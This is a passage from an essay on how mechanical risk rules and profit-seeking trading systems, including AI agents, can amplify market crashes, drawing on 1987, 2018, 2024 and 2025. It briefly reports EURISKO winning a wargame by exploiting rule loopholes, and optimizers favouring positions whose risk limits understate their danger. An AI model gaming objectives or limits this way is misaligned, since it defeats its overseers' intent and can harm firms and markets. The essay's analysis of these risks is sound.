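|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold, 60% in shares | £60m | none |
| Constant mix, 60% in shares | £60m | buys £1.2m |
| Leveraged fund, twice the daily return | £200m | sells £10m |
| Inverse fund, minus one times the daily return | −£100m | sells £10m |
| Portfolio insurance, multiplier 5, floor £80m | £100m | sells £20m |
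| Volatility target of 10%, measured volatility up from 10% to 20% | £100m | sells £47.5m |

It would take about 17 of these constant-mix funds to buy what one insured fund of the same size sells. Perold and Sharpe note that buy-and-hold is the only rule everyone could follow at once, since every seller needs a buyer. They expected the market to limit how popular the other rules become. If too many investors buy portfolio insurance, prices swing more and those who buy during falls earn more, which should attract more such buyers. This may work over several years, but it helps little on a day when the sellers are already in the market and the new buyers haven't yet arrived.

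### When a volatility target sells

Under a volatility target, the permitted holding is the target divided by measured volatility, so it halves when volatility doubles. The rule does not include the price, so if prices fall while measured volatility stays the same, the fund buys, as a constant-mix fund would.

A small rise in measured volatility can switch a volatility-target fund from buying to selling. In the opening example, the fund would have bought shares if measured volatility had stayed at 20%, but would have sold them if it had risen above about 20.9%.

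Market falls and volatility tend to occur together. Fortune (1993), in *Stock Market Crashes*, examined 3,141 trading days on the American stock market between 1980 and 1992. Other things being equal, the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices was about 7% wider on falling days than on rising ones. This average difference is modest, but a sharp fall by itself raises measured volatility as soon as it enters the data.

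The speed of a fall therefore matters more to these funds than its size. A volatility-target fund may keep buying while shares lose 20% in small, even steps over a year, but it will almost certainly sell if they lose 10% in two days. It may also sell after a sudden jump in prices, because sharp rises increase most measures of volatility just as sharp falls do.

### Where a loss limit starts

The simplest loss limit is a stop-loss rule, which sells the whole position only when the loss reaches a set level. Portfolio insurance sells gradually as prices fall. Under either rule, whether to buy or sell can depend on the starting point used to measure the loss.

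Perold and Sharpe give the example of a fund that holds shares worth twice its cushion, the amount by which its value exceeds a floor. If the fund keeps resetting the floor to 80% of its current value, the cushion is always 20% of the fund, so the fund always holds 40% in shares. This makes it a constant-mix fund, which buys as prices fall and has no protection against a long decline. If the investor instead raises the floor after gains and never lowers it, the fund sells in falls and may sell in rises as well.

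Two LLM agents given the same vague instruction, "never lose more than 20%", could therefore trade in opposite directions in a crash if they assume different starting points for measuring the loss.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, led by Nicholas Brady, to investigate the crash of October 1987. Its report (1988) found that institutions had between $60bn and $90bn of shares under portfolio insurance. This was only about 2% of the American market, based on the report's figures for share ownership.

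The formulas were fixed, but people applied them. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) explains that portfolio insurers ran their models periodically and traded in batches. They mostly sold stock index futures, which are contracts on the future value of a share index and were cheaper to trade than the shares. The selling spread to the shares through index arbitrage, in which traders buy whichever of the two is cheaper and sell the other.

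Poor trade figures, higher interest rates and a proposal to tax takeovers had already lowered prices by about 10% between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October. Under a typical model, insurers would sell more than 20% of a portfolio after such a fall. Even on the lower estimate of insured assets, they should have sold at least $12bn by Friday evening, but had sold less than $4bn. One adviser told its client over the weekend to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

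On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index lost 22.6%. The commission's data on large futures traders show how much of the selling came from insurers, leaving out the exchange's own market makers:

| Date | Insurers' sales of futures | Share of identified sales |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October | $0.5bn | 14% |
| 15 October | $1.0bn | 19% |
| 16 October | $2.1bn | 26% |
| 19 October | $4.0bn | 43% |
| 20 October | $2.8bn | 38% |

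On the New York Stock Exchange, three insurers sold just under $2bn of shares on the Monday, out of total sales of just under $21bn. All this was still a small fraction of the $20bn to $30bn of sales that the commission estimated the insurers' formulas required over those few days.

Other traders could see the insurers falling behind. The commission found that a few aggressive institutions sold early, hoping to buy back at lower prices. But in its data, traders of this type also appear to have absorbed some of the selling. On the Monday they bought $4.5bn of futures and sold $2.6bn, though in shares they sold about $0.4bn more than they bought.

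At 12:15 p.m. on Tuesday, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in its index futures, which cut most insurers off from the market. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed just after 1 p.m., insurers began selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This is good evidence that their sales were moving prices, though the rise may have had other causes. The halt removed the very low futures prices that had been discouraging people from buying shares, and companies were announcing plans to buy back their own stock.

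### How much of the crash did it cause?

According to the cascade theory, portfolio insurers turned a moderate fall into a crash by selling futures, which set off index arbitrage, lower share prices and more selling by the insurers. Fortune called it perhaps the most widely held view of the crash. *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (Shiller, 1988) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, considered futures trading and the strategies based on it a significant factor in accelerating the declines, but not the sole cause. The American futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), was more sceptical. It thought the cascade theory described at most a brief and limited adjustment between futures and share prices, which was a result of a change in the market's overall level, not its cause.

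Shiller questioned whether portfolio insurance had changed what investors did. The strategy involves selling when prices fall, which many investors already did without it. In his survey just after the crash, 10.2% of institutional investors said they had some kind of stop-loss policy, but only 5.5% used portfolio insurance. If the insured investors would have sold anyway, their share of the day's trading overstates the effect of portfolio insurance.

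That objection is fair but probably goes too far. The commission found that insured assets more than quadrupled during 1987, and it seems unlikely that every new client had already been following an equivalent rule by instinct. Shiller accepted that publicity for the product may have made such selling more common, but he gave more weight to investors' state of mind. About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions he surveyed had been thinking or talking about the 1929 crash in the days before the 1987 crash.

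In a study described by Fortune, the economist Richard Roll compared stock markets in 22 countries, all of which fell that month. He found no significant link between the size of a country's crash and whether index futures or options were traded there. A worldwide crash evidently did not require American-style portfolio insurance. But 22 countries are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the comparison can't show how far American prices would have fallen without portfolio insurance.

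Ordinary economic news explains the market's fall in the first days better than its fall on the Monday. Fortune calculated that the rise in long-term interest rates between 13 and 16 October could account for a fall in share prices of about 6.4%, while the actual fall was about 10%. He concluded that the crash as a whole was considerably larger than such fundamental causes could explain.

The insurers' direct sales also seem too small to explain Monday's fall on their own. They sold about $6bn of shares and futures in markets where almost $41bn changed hands. Each $1bn of their sales would have had to lower prices by nearly 4% to account for the whole fall. The cascade theory is more plausible if it includes people who sold, or chose not to buy, because they expected the insurers to sell.

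### The volatility funds of 5 February 2018

The next well-documented case, on 5 February 2018, involved much smaller funds and a more exact rule. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, fell by about 4% that day. The VIX, which measures the volatility options traders expect in the S&P 500 over the next month, rose by 20 points, its largest daily increase since the 1987 crash.

*The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, traces much of this jump to exchange-traded products that let investors bet on the VIX. Leveraged products were designed to return a multiple of the daily change in VIX futures, and inverse products the opposite of that change. Both rebalanced every day near the close of trading.

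The m(m − 1) formula shows why the two kinds traded in the same direction. A product with $200m of assets that is designed to return twice the daily change in VIX futures holds $400m of them. If the futures rise by 50%, its assets grow to $400m and its futures to $600m. It now needs $800m of futures, so it buys $200m. An inverse product of the same size starts with a $200m short position in VIX futures. After the same rise, its assets have shrunk to $100m and its short position has grown to $300m. It also has to buy $200m of futures, to cut the short position to $100m and match its assets.

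Other traders knew this, and they appear to have started bidding up VIX futures at around 3:30 p.m. Higher prices forced the products to buy more, which raised prices again. At 4:08 p.m., traders exchanged 115,862 contracts in a single minute, about a quarter of the market. One inverse product lost 84% of its value, and its issuer closed it.

The products' purchases of VIX futures affected share prices partly through the dealers who sold the futures. These dealers sold S&P 500 futures to protect themselves, which put further pressure on share prices. BIS found that peaks and troughs in VIX futures came shortly before those in S&P 500 futures, which fits this explanation.

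The leveraged and inverse products that BIS examined had about $4bn of assets between them, which was tiny compared with the American stock market but large compared with the supply of VIX futures in the last minutes of the day. Everyone knew when the products would trade and in which direction, which made things worse.

The wider damage was limited. *Is the tail wagging the dog* (Maizels, 2018), a Bank of England staff blog post, notes that volatility in interest rates and currencies moved much less than the VIX. *Volatility Strikes Back* (Antoshin, Cortes and colleagues, 2018) also found that the turbulence stayed within equity markets, but treats it as an example of how sudden moves can expose weaknesses elsewhere.

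These products are bets on volatility itself, whereas volatility-target funds hold ordinary assets and sell them when volatility rises. The events of 5 February are therefore strong evidence about daily rebalancing to a fixed multiple, but only indirect evidence about volatility targets.

### August 2024 and April 2025

On 5 August 2024 the VIX passed 60 outside normal trading hours, and Japan's TOPIX index fell 12% in a day. A mildly disappointing American jobs report, which followed a rise in Japanese interest rates, triggered the turmoil.

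*The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* (Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues, 2024) attributes most of the amplification to leverage. Many investors had entered carry trades, borrowing cheaply in yen to buy higher-yielding assets elsewhere, which makes steady profits only while markets are calm. The paper roughly estimates these positions at $250bn. When volatility rose, investors had to sell to meet margin calls, and Japan's clearing house raised the initial margin for bets on rising share indices by 60% to 80%. BIS's *Hedge fund exposure to the carry trade* (2024) adds that the sell-off was particularly broad in markets where hedge funds had concentrated positions.

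Aquilina and colleagues do not include volatility-target funds among the amplifiers they describe. The most similar funds they mention are managed futures funds, which follow price trends, and they say only that these may have added to the moves. Investors were clearly following a rule of cutting positions when volatility rose, but lenders and clearing houses imposed much of it through margin requirements.

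The VIX also rose partly because of how it is calculated. *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024* (2024) explains that the index uses the prices dealers quote for options, whether or not anyone trades at them. Dealers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, particularly for options that protect against falls, which contributed to the jump. The VIX funds that mattered so much in 2018 were unlikely to be the main cause in 2024. But a fund that sized its holdings by the VIX that morning would have sold shares partly because dealers had become cautious about quoting options.

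By Friday 9 August the S&P 500 had regained its losses since Monday, without any intervention by public authorities. A fund that sold on the Monday and waited for calm before buying back would probably have paid more for the same shares than it had sold them for.

The fall of April 2025 had a more substantial cause: President Trump's announcement of sweeping tariffs. The S&P 500 lost about 4.8% on 3 April and 6% on 4 April, then gained 9.5% on 9 April, when he paused many of the tariffs.

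Suppose a fund had a volatility target of 12%, measured volatility over the last 20 trading days, and had seen shares move by 1% a day before these returns. It would have started with about 76% of its money in shares. After the two days of losses, it would have cut this to 39%, and its selling would have added to the fall. It would have sold again after the rally of 9 April, cutting the holding to about 26%, because a gain of 9.5% also raises measured volatility.

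This calculation uses the index rather than records of real funds' trades, and many funds measure volatility differently or limit how fast they trade. Published figures for sales by volatility-target funds usually come from banks and brokers, which tend to estimate the sales from an assumed rule and assumed total assets. Their figures are therefore better evidence of the likely direction of trading than of its amount.

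### Good for the fund, bad for the market?

A single investor has a reasonable case for scaling holdings by volatility. When volatility doubles, the expected return on shares usually does not, so the expected return per unit of risk falls. Moreira and Muir (2017), in *Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, tested a stronger rule that divides the holding by the square of volatility, so that a doubling of volatility cuts the holding to a quarter. This rule improved returns relative to risk for the American stock market and for several other well-known investment strategies.

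Later tests were less favourable. *On the Performance of Volatility-Managed Portfolios* (Cederburg, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2020) examined 103 equity strategies and found that scaling them by volatility did not systematically improve their performance. The better results often depended on combining the scaled and original strategies in proportions an investor could have known only afterwards. Versions that an investor could have followed at the time generally did worse than the original strategy.

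Even the favourable results provide little evidence about how the rule affects markets, because the tests apply it to past prices and assume that its sales would not have changed them. That assumption fails if many funds follow the same signal.

Portfolio insurance has a similar problem. An investor who must have £80m to meet future obligations has good reason to sell as the fund falls towards that level. But in 1987 the investors who most needed protection had to sell when there were few buyers. S&P 500 futures, which portfolio insurers mainly used, fell by 29% on 19 October, while the index fell by about 20%. A fund that sold futures late in the day sold at a much lower price than the one used in its model.

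The effect of these rules on a falling market depends on how much they sell in a day compared with how much others are willing to buy that day. Defenders of the rules point out that the funds are small compared with the market. This is true of both historical cases, but it is a poor measure of the pressure their sales put on prices. Insured portfolios made up about 2% of American shares in 1987, yet by the Friday evening their formulas required at least $12bn of sales. The whole New York Stock Exchange traded about $21bn on the Monday, when more than three times the usual number of shares changed hands.

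Slower trading reduces this daily amount. If the volatility-target fund in the table spread its £47.5m of sales over ten days, it would sell £4.75m a day and could cancel the remaining sales if volatility fell back. In August 2024, a fund on this schedule would have made at most half its planned sales by the time the S&P 500 had recovered. Spreading sales out does leave a fund with more risk than it promised for several days, but many investors could probably accept that.

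Delay is more dangerous for an insured fund. With a multiplier of 5, a fall of more than 20% before the fund can trade will take it below its floor, and the Dow fell further than that in one day in October 1987. Unfinished sales can also attract traders who want to sell first, as the insurers' backlog did that weekend. A lower multiplier reduces both risks. At a multiplier of 2, the £100m fund with a floor of £80m would hold only £40m in shares, sell £2m after a 5% fall and stay above its floor unless shares lost half their value before it could trade. But it would earn much less when prices rose, which is why an investor might choose the higher multiplier.

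## How can a risk measure be mis-specified, and what does a system do with the error?

The worked examples so far assumed that each rule's risk estimates were correct. When an estimate is wrong, a fixed rule passes the error on in proportion, so if measured volatility doubles by mistake, a volatility target halves the position. An optimizer, a program that searches for the most profitable position its risk limit allows, can do more harm. It tends to fill the portfolio with positions whose risk is understated, because they appear to offer unusually high returns for their risk.

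### Losses beyond the threshold

Suppose a position earns £2m with a probability of 99.1% and loses £100m with a probability of 0.9%, much like selling insurance against a rare disaster. The position loses money less than 1% of the time, so its 99% VaR shows no loss. Its expected shortfall is about £90m, because nine-tenths of the worst 1% of cases are losses of £100m.

The position has an expected profit of about £1.1m and a VaR of zero, so an optimizer under a VaR limit will take it. The optimizer could also take ten such positions on the same event, which together have a 0.9% chance of losing £1bn and still have a VaR of zero. If the probability of the loss were 1.1%, the VaR of a single position would be £100m and the limit might forbid it. The optimizer therefore favours positions whose large losses are just rare enough for VaR to exclude them.

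VaR can also favour concentration. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Danielsson, 2001), an early critique of VaR-based regulation, gives an example with 100 different bonds. Each has a face value of $100, pays $2 and has a 1% chance of losing its whole value. An investor who buys one of each has a VaR at 5% of $106, which is the loss if three default. An investor who buys 100 of the same bond has a 1% chance of losing $10,000, but because that chance is below 5%, the VaR at 5% is a gain of $200. A program designed to minimize VaR would choose the second portfolio.

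Danielsson also describes option trades that lower a bank's reported VaR to the level it wants, but reduce its expected profit and increase its possible losses. Regulations allow this when they control only one point in the distribution of outcomes. An optimizer with access to options could arrive at a similar trade without anyone intending it, if the extra room under the limit was worth more than the trade cost.

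Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out what a rational investor does under a VaR limit. The paper is theoretical and does not mention software, but its investor maximizes an objective under a constraint, much as an optimizer does. The investor cares about wealth at the end of a period and may have no more than, say, a 1% chance of finishing below a floor. Protection is most expensive against the worst markets, so the investor buys full protection against moderate losses and none against the worst outcomes, which have a total probability of exactly 1%. The investor pays for this protection partly by giving up wealth in those worst markets, so losses there are larger than they would have been without any limit.

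Compared with having no limit, the extra loss under a VaR limit is small, between 1% and 10% in Basak and Shapiro's calculations. But in about half of the 81 cases they calculated, an investor under a VaR limit lost at least twice as much in the worst markets as one under a limit on the expected size of losses, and in some cases ten times as much. The two limits gave almost the same result for cautious investors over short periods. The case against VaR here is mainly that it gives up protection a better limit would provide.

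The investor's trading also changes direction during a fall. At first the investor sells, as a portfolio insurer would. As the market nears the region without protection, the investor buys, because a rebound could still lift the portfolio above the floor, and may end up with more shares than an investor with no limit. If the market falls much further, the investor gives up on the floor and cuts back to an ordinary holding. The banks in the leverage-cycle models only sell during a fall, because they have to meet their VaR limit continuously, whereas Basak and Shapiro's investor has to meet it only at the end of the period.

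In their model of a whole market, VaR limits raise volatility when prices are low and reduce it when prices are high. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg extended the model in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* and found that investors with VaR limits tend to reduce volatility, though with undesirable effects in some cases. The extra losses in the worst markets also depend partly on prices moving smoothly. In *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, the possibility of sudden jumps pushes the investor towards full portfolio insurance, which reduces those losses. But an investor who underestimates the jumps will breach the VaR limit.

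Replacing VaR with expected shortfall helps only if the rare loss is in the data. If the £100m disaster has a 0.9% chance of happening on any day, a program that looks back over 250 trading days has about a 10% chance of finding no disaster. It would then estimate an expected shortfall of zero. If the daily chance were 0.1%, the data would contain no disaster 78% of the time. Macrosynergy's *The risks in statistical risk measures* summarizes research by Danielsson and Chen Zhou, who found that risk estimates would need about half a century of daily data to behave as theory predicts.

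### Estimates that react too fast or too slowly

Whoever designs a risk measure must decide how much weight to give to recent days. One common method, exponential weighting, updates the variance (the square of volatility) every day. With a decay factor of 0.94,

new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (today's return)²

Another method gives each of the last 250 trading days the same weight.

Suppose shares have moved by 1% a day for more than a year and then fall by 5% in one day. Under exponential weighting, the variance rises from 1 to 2.44 and measured volatility from 1% to 1.56%. A fund whose permitted holding is inversely proportional to volatility has to cut that holding by 36%. The 250-day estimate rises only to 1.05%, which cuts the permitted holding by less than 5%. One fund would therefore sell about eight times as much as another with the same target and price data.

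The better estimate for the fund depends on what happens next. The table shows permitted holdings as a percentage of their level before the fall.

| | Volatility, exponential weighting | Permitted holding | Volatility, 250-day estimate | Permitted holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 1.00% | 100% | 1.00% | 100% |
| Just after the 5% fall | 1.56% | 64% | 1.05% | 96% |
| 20 days later, if daily moves return to 1% | 1.19% | 84% | 1.05% | 96% |
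| 20 days later, if daily moves are 3% | 2.66% | 38% | 1.32% | 76% |

If the market calms down, the fund with the fast estimate has needlessly sold into the fall and spends the following weeks buying back. If daily moves stay at 3%, the fund should hold a third of its original position, but the slow estimate still permits more than twice that. A year later, when the 5% fall leaves the 250-day window, the slow estimate of volatility drops overnight and the fund buys shares, although nothing has happened in the market that day.

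Danielsson tested standard statistical models, none of them learning agents, on shares, bonds, currencies and commodities in the 1990s. It was not uncommon for VaR estimates to double from one day to the next and then fall back. In late 1997, Hong Kong's Hang Seng index fell by more than 15% in a day and then rebounded by 18%. One fast-reacting model put the one-day VaR as high as 19%. The rebound destabilised its estimates more than the crash did, and they took more than a month to settle.

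Danielsson found that models using shorter data windows reacted faster but forecast no more accurately than those using longer ones, and he preferred longer windows because their estimates were steadier. None of the models was reliable. With one standard method, losses exceeded VaR between 0.37 and 2.18 times as often as they should have, depending on the asset and the window. He also reports anecdotal evidence that many banks smoothed their VaR figures, for example by updating part of the model only every three months. This probably reduced forced selling, but it meant the banks were not strictly following their own models.

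A long calm produces the opposite error. If daily moves stay at 0.5% for a year, both methods let the fund double its holding, although the calm may be a very poor guide to the size of the next shock. If shares then fall by 5% in a day, the fund loses twice as much as it would have on its original holding. The exponentially weighted estimate jumps from 0.5% to 1.32%, which cuts the permitted holding by 62%. That cut applies to a doubled holding, so the fund sells more than three times as much as it would have after the same fall in ordinary times.

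Danielsson thinks something similar happened in the Russian crisis of 1998. Volatility had been low for about five years, and many institutions used similar models and limits. When the volatility of some assets jumped from 16 to 40, it breached many of those limits, and investors generally fled to safer assets. A limit inversely proportional to volatility would have required a firm to sell 60% of its holdings of such an asset. Danielsson does not measure how much of the selling came from the limits, so the episode only illustrates how the mechanism could have worked.

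### Training on prices the agent cannot move

Most risk models assume that the forecaster can't affect prices, just as a meteorologist can't affect the weather (the comparison is Danielsson's). This assumption fails when a firm is large or when many firms act on the same forecast. A VaR figure based on past prices leaves out the loss a firm will cause itself when its selling pushes prices down.

A learning agent trained on historical data inherits this omission. If it sells £100m of shares during training, the next price in the record is the same as if it had sold nothing. Its reward is based on a price that the sale would have lowered, so it learns that selling quickly is cheap. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) notes that historical data do not capture how market conditions change in response to an agent's trades. Testing the agent on later data does not reveal the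 error, because the agent's trades cannot move those prices either.

Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, criticize the common shortcut of charging agents a flat fee of 0.1% per trade. In real markets, price impact is roughly proportional to volatility and to the square root of the order's share of daily trading:

price change = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

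Here σ is daily volatility, Q is the size of the order, V is the average daily volume and Y is a number between about 0.5 and 1. If Y is 1, an order for a quarter of a day's volume moves the price by 0.5% when daily volatility is 1%, and by 2.5% when volatility is 5%. The flat fee is the same in both cases, so it understates trading costs the most when markets are under stress.

Deep hedging is a good example of the problem. Firms that hold or have sold options hedge them by trading the underlying shares or index, and in deep hedging a neural network learns how much to trade. Its training often penalizes losses more than it rewards gains, which makes it a form of risk-sensitive reinforcement learning. In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) used historical prices to train agents to hedge call options on the S&P 500 by selling the index short. The agents' reward penalized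 daily losses but largely ignored gains.

In tests on each year from 2015 to 2023, the agents usually sold less of the index than the standard Black-Scholes formula prescribes. They had learned that when the index falls, the volatility implied by option prices tends to rise, which supports the price of a call. The smaller hedge often improved results, but it led to losses on bad days in 2022 and made results more variable in 2023, when the link between the index and volatility was unusually weak. These failures came from changing market conditions, not from price impact. Zernikov set trading costs to zero to isolate the effect of the model, so the tests did not measure what would happen if the agent's own orders moved the market.

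Simulators can include price impact, but researchers don't always use it. The framework in *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a term for each trade's lasting effect on the price, but the reported experiments set that term to zero. This matters because agents tend to carry what they learn in a simulator into real markets. *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent trained in simulation was competitive with conventional hedges on real data, but that it behaved much as it had in training and probably shared the simulator's shortcomings. The yearly samples were too small for strong statistical claims.

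When training includes price impact, agents may trade much less. A firm that has sold call options hedges by holding shares, and must buy more as their price rises and sell as it falls. This trading transmits shocks. In a stressed simulation in *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (2025), a full hedge for such a firm would have required buying about 75 units of the underlying asset. The agent bought only about 50 at first, because the price impact of buying the rest at once would have cost more than the extra hedging was worth. With a smaller hedge, the firm has less to sell if prices fall but is more exposed if they rise.

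Abbade and Costa trained agents on stocks in the NASDAQ 100 index, once with the flat fee and once with costs that grew with the size of the order. In the most extreme case, the second cost model cut the daily trading of an agent with default settings from 19% of its portfolio to 1%, and its average daily costs from $200,000 to $8,000. Its total return fell only from 22% to 18%, and its volatility also declined. After the researchers tuned the same algorithm, the change in costs reduced daily trading only from 4% to 3%. In a separate test with leverage, one agent did much better with realistic costs and another did worse. These results show that omitting price impact can cause heavy overtrading, but the study did not test how the agents would behave in a crash.

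Including price impact corrects only part of the error. An agent that accounts for its own price impact will spread out its sales to protect its profit, but it has no reason to consider the losses those sales cause other firms.

### Few crises to learn from

Even perfect records of past prices contain few crises. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, cite a database in which a typical developed country suffers a systemic financial crisis one year out of 43. They argue that crises share basic causes, such as high leverage and a rush into the most liquid assets, but that the details differ each time. In 2008 the crucial detail was how banks had packaged and held subprime mortgages, and the authorities learned which data mattered only after the crisis had begun.

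This scarcity makes it hard to specify an objective. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that financial institutions maximize profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and try to survive on the remaining day. Suppose an agent's reward is total profit. One strategy earns £1m a day for 999 days and then loses £500m, for a total of £499m. Another earns £0.4m on each of the 1,000 days, for a total of £400m. The agent will prefer the first, even if its firm has only £200m of capital when the loss comes and would not survive it. If the training data leave out the last day, the first strategy looks better still.

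Danielsson and Uthemann illustrate mis-specified objectives with EURISKO, a program that won a naval wargame in the 1980s partly by sinking its own slowest ships to keep the fleet manoeuvrable. The organizers changed the rules after each of its three victories. Its creator said that it had found loopholes in the rules rather than general principles of fleet design. A program must be told not to sink friendly ships, which a human admiral already knows, and nobody can list every such instruction in advance.

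Adding survival to the objective would protect the firm but not necessarily the market. When markets come under stress, the best way to survive may be to sell quickly and stop lending, which spreads the shock. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to do this faster than people, and develop the idea in separate work on crises.

They argue that trust in an AI system builds up in the years between crises. The system starts with routine tasks that have plenty of data and fixed rules. Because it is cheap and works well, managers then give it harder tasks, including some with little relevant data. Eventually the organization may depend on it so heavily that turning it off seems too dangerous.

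A good record in calm years is weak evidence of how a system will perform in a crisis, because a badly designed system could have the same record as a good one. If a crisis occurs in one year out of 43 on average, and each year's risk is independent, a system has about a 79% chance of running for ten years without one.

The paper's scorecard seems to suggest the opposite. It rates a firm's routine risk management as well suited to AI because the data are ample, the objectives mostly clear and the consequences of mistakes moderate. It lists severe market turmoil separately, with rare data and complex objectives. But a firm would normally use the same risk system in both situations, so the program that sets position limits in calm markets would still set them when prices start to collapse, unless someone has arranged for it to hand over control.

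### Do human risk managers do any better?

Human risk managers have the same few crises to learn from as AI does. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, argues that they are still less likely than AI to miss dangers that nobody has measured, because they can draw on experience and theory. Its main example, the subprime crisis, is a poor one because people ran and supervised the banks, and most of them missed the danger. Human regulators and fund managers also had not planned for a rise in gilt yields as large as the one that set off the LDI crisis in 2022. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that people struggle with crises, and claim only that the task is at least as difficult for AI.

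The column, which cites work from 2017, also predates LLM agents, whose training texts include many accounts of past crashes and economists' explanations of them. Such training weakens the claim that AI has no theory to draw on, but it doesn't prove that an LLM agent would recognize a new kind of crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann found that ChatGPT gave a sensible answer when asked whether admirals may sink their own ships. They point out that its training texts probably included accounts of EURISKO, and they don't know what it would have answered without them.

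People have a stronger advantage once a crisis has begun, because they can change the objective. Danielsson and Uthemann note that governments have suspended laws that blocked a rescue, and that in 1992 Sweden devised a new way to separate banks' bad assets from their good ones. Inside a firm, a manager can decide that a risk limit makes no sense that day. But a manager may also use this freedom to hide losses or to gamble on a recovery. And a manager who has watched a program perform well for ten years may not be ready to overrule it.

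Risk managers still need some measure of risk. Jan-Peter Onstwedder, a risk manager quoted in another VoxEU column, accepted that every model based on the past has shortcomings, but said he needed something practical and objective to set and enforce limits. He asked critics to offer an alternative.

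## Does a profit objective make a system buy in a fall or join the selling?

Risk limits restrict what a trading system may hold, but within those limits most systems pursue profit. There is a good argument that this should make them absorb shocks. If a share is worth £100 and a hurried seller pushes its price down to £90, anyone who knows its value can buy it and earn £10 when the price recovers. At £80 the gain is £20, so a profit-seeking trader should want to buy more as the price falls. Economists call this arbitrage, and it is their usual explanation of why prices stay close to values.

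The argument assumes that the trader can hold the share until the price recovers and that selling it in the meantime would not be more profitable. Either assumption can fail during market stress.

### Running out of capital

Even a trader who is certain to be right can run out of money before the trade pays off. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the example of two identical futures contracts on German government bonds, priced at DM240,000 (Deutschmarks) in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and posts DM6,500 of margin. The prices must meet by the time the contracts expire, so the trade will earn DM5,000. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, the trader has to pay DM5,000 at once. Holding the position from then until expiry would earn DM10,000, but the trader may not have the money to do so.

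Most professional traders invest other people's money, which makes the problem worse. Their investors often don't understand the strategy, so they may reasonably take a loss as a sign that the trader is less able than they thought. If they withdraw money, the trader has to sell when buying would be most profitable.

This example uses invented figures but follows Shleifer and Vishny's model. An issue of shares is worth £100m. Pessimistic investors put only £70m into it, and arbitrageurs, who know the true value, invest all of their £20m, so the whole issue trades at £90m. The pessimists then cut their investment to £60m. What the arbitrageurs do next depends on their own investors.

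| Arbitrageurs' investors | Arbitrageurs' money | Price of the whole issue | Arbitrageurs' trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all losses | £20m | £80m | add an eighth to their holding |
| Neither add nor withdraw money | £17.1m | £77.1m | none |
| Withdraw £1 for every £1 lost | £12m | £72m | sell a quarter of their holding |

In the last case, the arbitrageurs buy at a price that offers an 11% return and later sell at one that offers 39%, though their objective and their knowledge of the value haven't changed. If they foresee such withdrawals, they may invest less at the start, which leaves them with more cash later but does less to limit the initial fall.

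This theory is about human fund managers, and the size of the effect depends on what their investors believe. If investors know that all the traders in a market are equally skilled, they have no reason to blame a loss on a lack of skill, and in the model they expect higher returns after it. Investors in a fund run by a neural network would probably find it harder to judge whether a loss reflects a lack of skill, since even the fund's managers may not be able to explain its trades.

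### Profiting from other people's sales

A trader with plenty of capital may still prefer to sell. In *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (1990), De Long, Shleifer and colleagues studied markets in which some investors buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. A speculator who expects these trend-followers to buy can buy before them, and the resulting price rise may attract more of them. De Long and colleagues showed that prices can swing more widely around assets' true values when there are more such speculators.

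The same reasoning applies to a fall. Suppose bad news lowers a share's value from £100 to £98. Speculators expect trend-followers to sell tomorrow, so they sell today until the price reaches £96. The trend-followers react to a 4% fall instead of a 2% one, and their sales take the price to £92. The speculators buy back only at that point, when the price has fallen four times as far as the news justified.

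Funds with fixed rules are especially easy to anticipate, as the volatility products apparently were on 5 February 2018. But *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2023), which adds trading dates and a piece of information to the 1990 model, finds that speculators may stabilize or destabilize prices, depending on the circumstances.

In *Predatory Trading*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005) analysed what happens when traders know that a firm has to sell. Suppose a fund in difficulty must sell 10m shares, and each million sold lowers the price by £1. If nobody else trades, the fund pushes the price from £100 to £90 and receives an average of £95 a share.

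Now suppose another trader sells 5m shares first, at an average of £97.50, which takes the price to £95. The fund then sells its 10m shares between £95 and £85, and the trader buys back 5m shares at an average of £87.50. The trader makes £50m, which is what the fund loses by selling at an average of £90 instead of £95. The price also falls by £15, instead of the £10 it would have fallen without the trader. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, a trader can even profit by causing a rival's distress.

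Predatory trading works only if few other buyers have money to spend. If enough traders with capital knew the shares were worth £100, they would buy at £95, and the price would never reach £85. In 1987, the same kinds of traders who sold ahead of the portfolio insurers also seem to have bought some of what the insurers sold.

Whether a profit-seeking system buys or sells also depends on the period over which its profit is scored. Suppose a share worth £100 trades at £90, and a forced seller will push it down to £85 tomorrow, but it will recover within a month. A system scored on each day's profit will sell today if it foresees the forced sale. A system scored on the month's profit will buy today if it doesn't foresee the sale. If it does foresee it, its best strategy is to sell today and buy tomorrow. A longer scoring period therefore makes buying more likely but doesn't remove the incentive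 to sell first. A language model told only to "maximise profit" has to infer the scoring period.

### Two markets with the same volatility

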